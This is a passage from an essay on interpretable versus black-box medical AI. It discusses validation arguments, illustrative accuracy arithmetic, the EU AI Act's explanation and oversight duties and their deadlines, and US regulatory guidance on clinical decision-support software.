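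Doctors already use some treatments without knowing how they work. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out the philosopher Alex John London's case for testing AI in randomised trials, as drugs are. One of his examples is aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. London calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

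Grote objects that a model's results may not carry over to another hospital in the same city, whereas a drug's results usually carry over to similar patients elsewhere. A system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes outperformed specialists during development, then could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Validation at new sites can reveal such failures, so the objection applies more to a single trial than to validation in general. But the sites have to differ in the features that the model might wrongly depend on. If a classifier depends on film markers, it will also pass at a second hospital that uses the same markers, and if it fails at a third, the accuracy figure won't show why.

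A model's measured accuracy may itself rest on a shortcut. *Beyond Explainability*, an essay by Hackstadt, a student ethics intern at Santa Clara University, describes a widely sold model for predicting sepsis. A 2021 investigation found that the model performed worse than its maker had stated and relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Hackstadt would use explanation methods only to audit whole models, never to justify a single prediction.

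### What an accuracy figure tells the doctor

Grote notes that a model with good overall accuracy may not be reliable in the individual case. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 films, the classifier labels 900 correctly and the radiologist 880. Both are right on 820, so the classifier alone is right on 80 and the radiologist alone on 60. On the 140 films where they disagree, the classifier is right 57% of the time. A radiologist who knows only that the model is 90% accurate would defer to it far too readily when they disagree.

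Validators could measure and publish the 57%, so the example partly supports their case. But the radiologist still faces nearly even odds, and a reason that could be checked against the film would help.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but interpretable system may serve patients better. Patients benefit from what doctors do with a prediction, and people often reject good advice from software, especially when they can't see how it works. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases (again, the numbers are invented). A black box is right in 92%, but they follow it only 30% of the time, while an interpretable model is right in 88% and they follow it 80% of the time. If the cases in which they follow the advice are typical, the results are:

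black box: 0.3 × 92% + 0.7 × 80% = 83.6%

interpretable model: 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 80% = 86.4%

The argument shows that this can happen but not how often, and it holds only if the interpretable model is worth following. If both models' accuracy drops to 70% at a new hospital, the same rates give 77% with the black box and 72% with the interpretable model, unless the interpretable model's explanations also lead doctors to follow it less often. The clinical experiments give little reason to expect that of heat maps, and Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in quite simple interpretable models because there was too much to take in. Patients may not share the preference for interpretability either. Hatherley and colleagues mention two citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other areas.

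They add that the trade-off may not be real. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who worked on the mammography model, argues that simple models often match deep networks on well-prepared data, particularly when the data consist of meaningful measurements. X-ray pixels aren't such measurements, so radiology is one of the harder fields in which to show this.

A trial could compare patient outcomes under the two kinds of system. Mukundan and colleagues caution that the result would apply only to the combination of model, doctors and routine tested. If doctors caught the model's errors during the trial, good outcomes would not justify using the model without doctors or show that the explanations were true.

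### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on high-risk systems. Medical devices can fall into this group through the product laws in Annex I, and systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring through the list in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. Four articles bear on explanations. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer:

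| Duty | What it requires | Annex III uses, such as credit | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The provider records the system's general logic, main design choices and testing | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | The deployer can interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People in charge can interpret the output, stay alert to over-reliance and override the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
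| Explanation to the person affected (Article 86) | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

The last row favours the loan applicant over the patient. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", but only for systems on the Annex III list, which does not normally include an X-ray classifier regulated as a medical device. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, which does not contain Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is unclear how much use the right is to anyone, including the applicant, before December 2027.

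The duties for medical devices may also shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, because product law already protects people equally well. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a plan to simplify medical device rules, would also change the Annex I list. A product's place on that list determines how much of the Act applies to it directly. Smaller firms may submit simpler technical documentation. Systems on the market before the duties begin do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly.

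None of the four articles, in their 2024 wording, covers what a provider or deployer should do when valid explanations conflict. A lender with two true explanations for refusing a loan could apparently give the applicant either one. Technical standards might settle such details, since a system that meets them counts as complying with the Act, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

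Mukundan and colleagues find a partial basis for their proposal in Article 10, which requires providers to address their assumptions about what their data measure. They would build on it by requiring any institution that relies on a claim to support it. If an employer's model predicts who will stay in a job for a year, and managers read a low score as a lack of diligence, publishing the model's attributions would show which features lowered the score but would not support the judgement about diligence. The employer would have to justify that judgement separately or drop it.

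### Guidance in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework also addresses some of these issues. According to Mukundan and colleagues, its playbook treats spurious correlations as a validation problem and recommends that developers document their assumptions and consult experts in the field.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a classifier that reads X-rays is still regulated as a device. Hackstadt reports that the Food and Drug Administration exempted certain decision-support tools from regulation on 6 January 2026, and considers this an ethical crisis.

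The condition that a doctor can review the basis for the advice matters more for a language model that works from a patient's notes. Such a model can always write out a basis, and the doctor can check whether it fits the notes and supports the advice, but not whether the advice depended on it.
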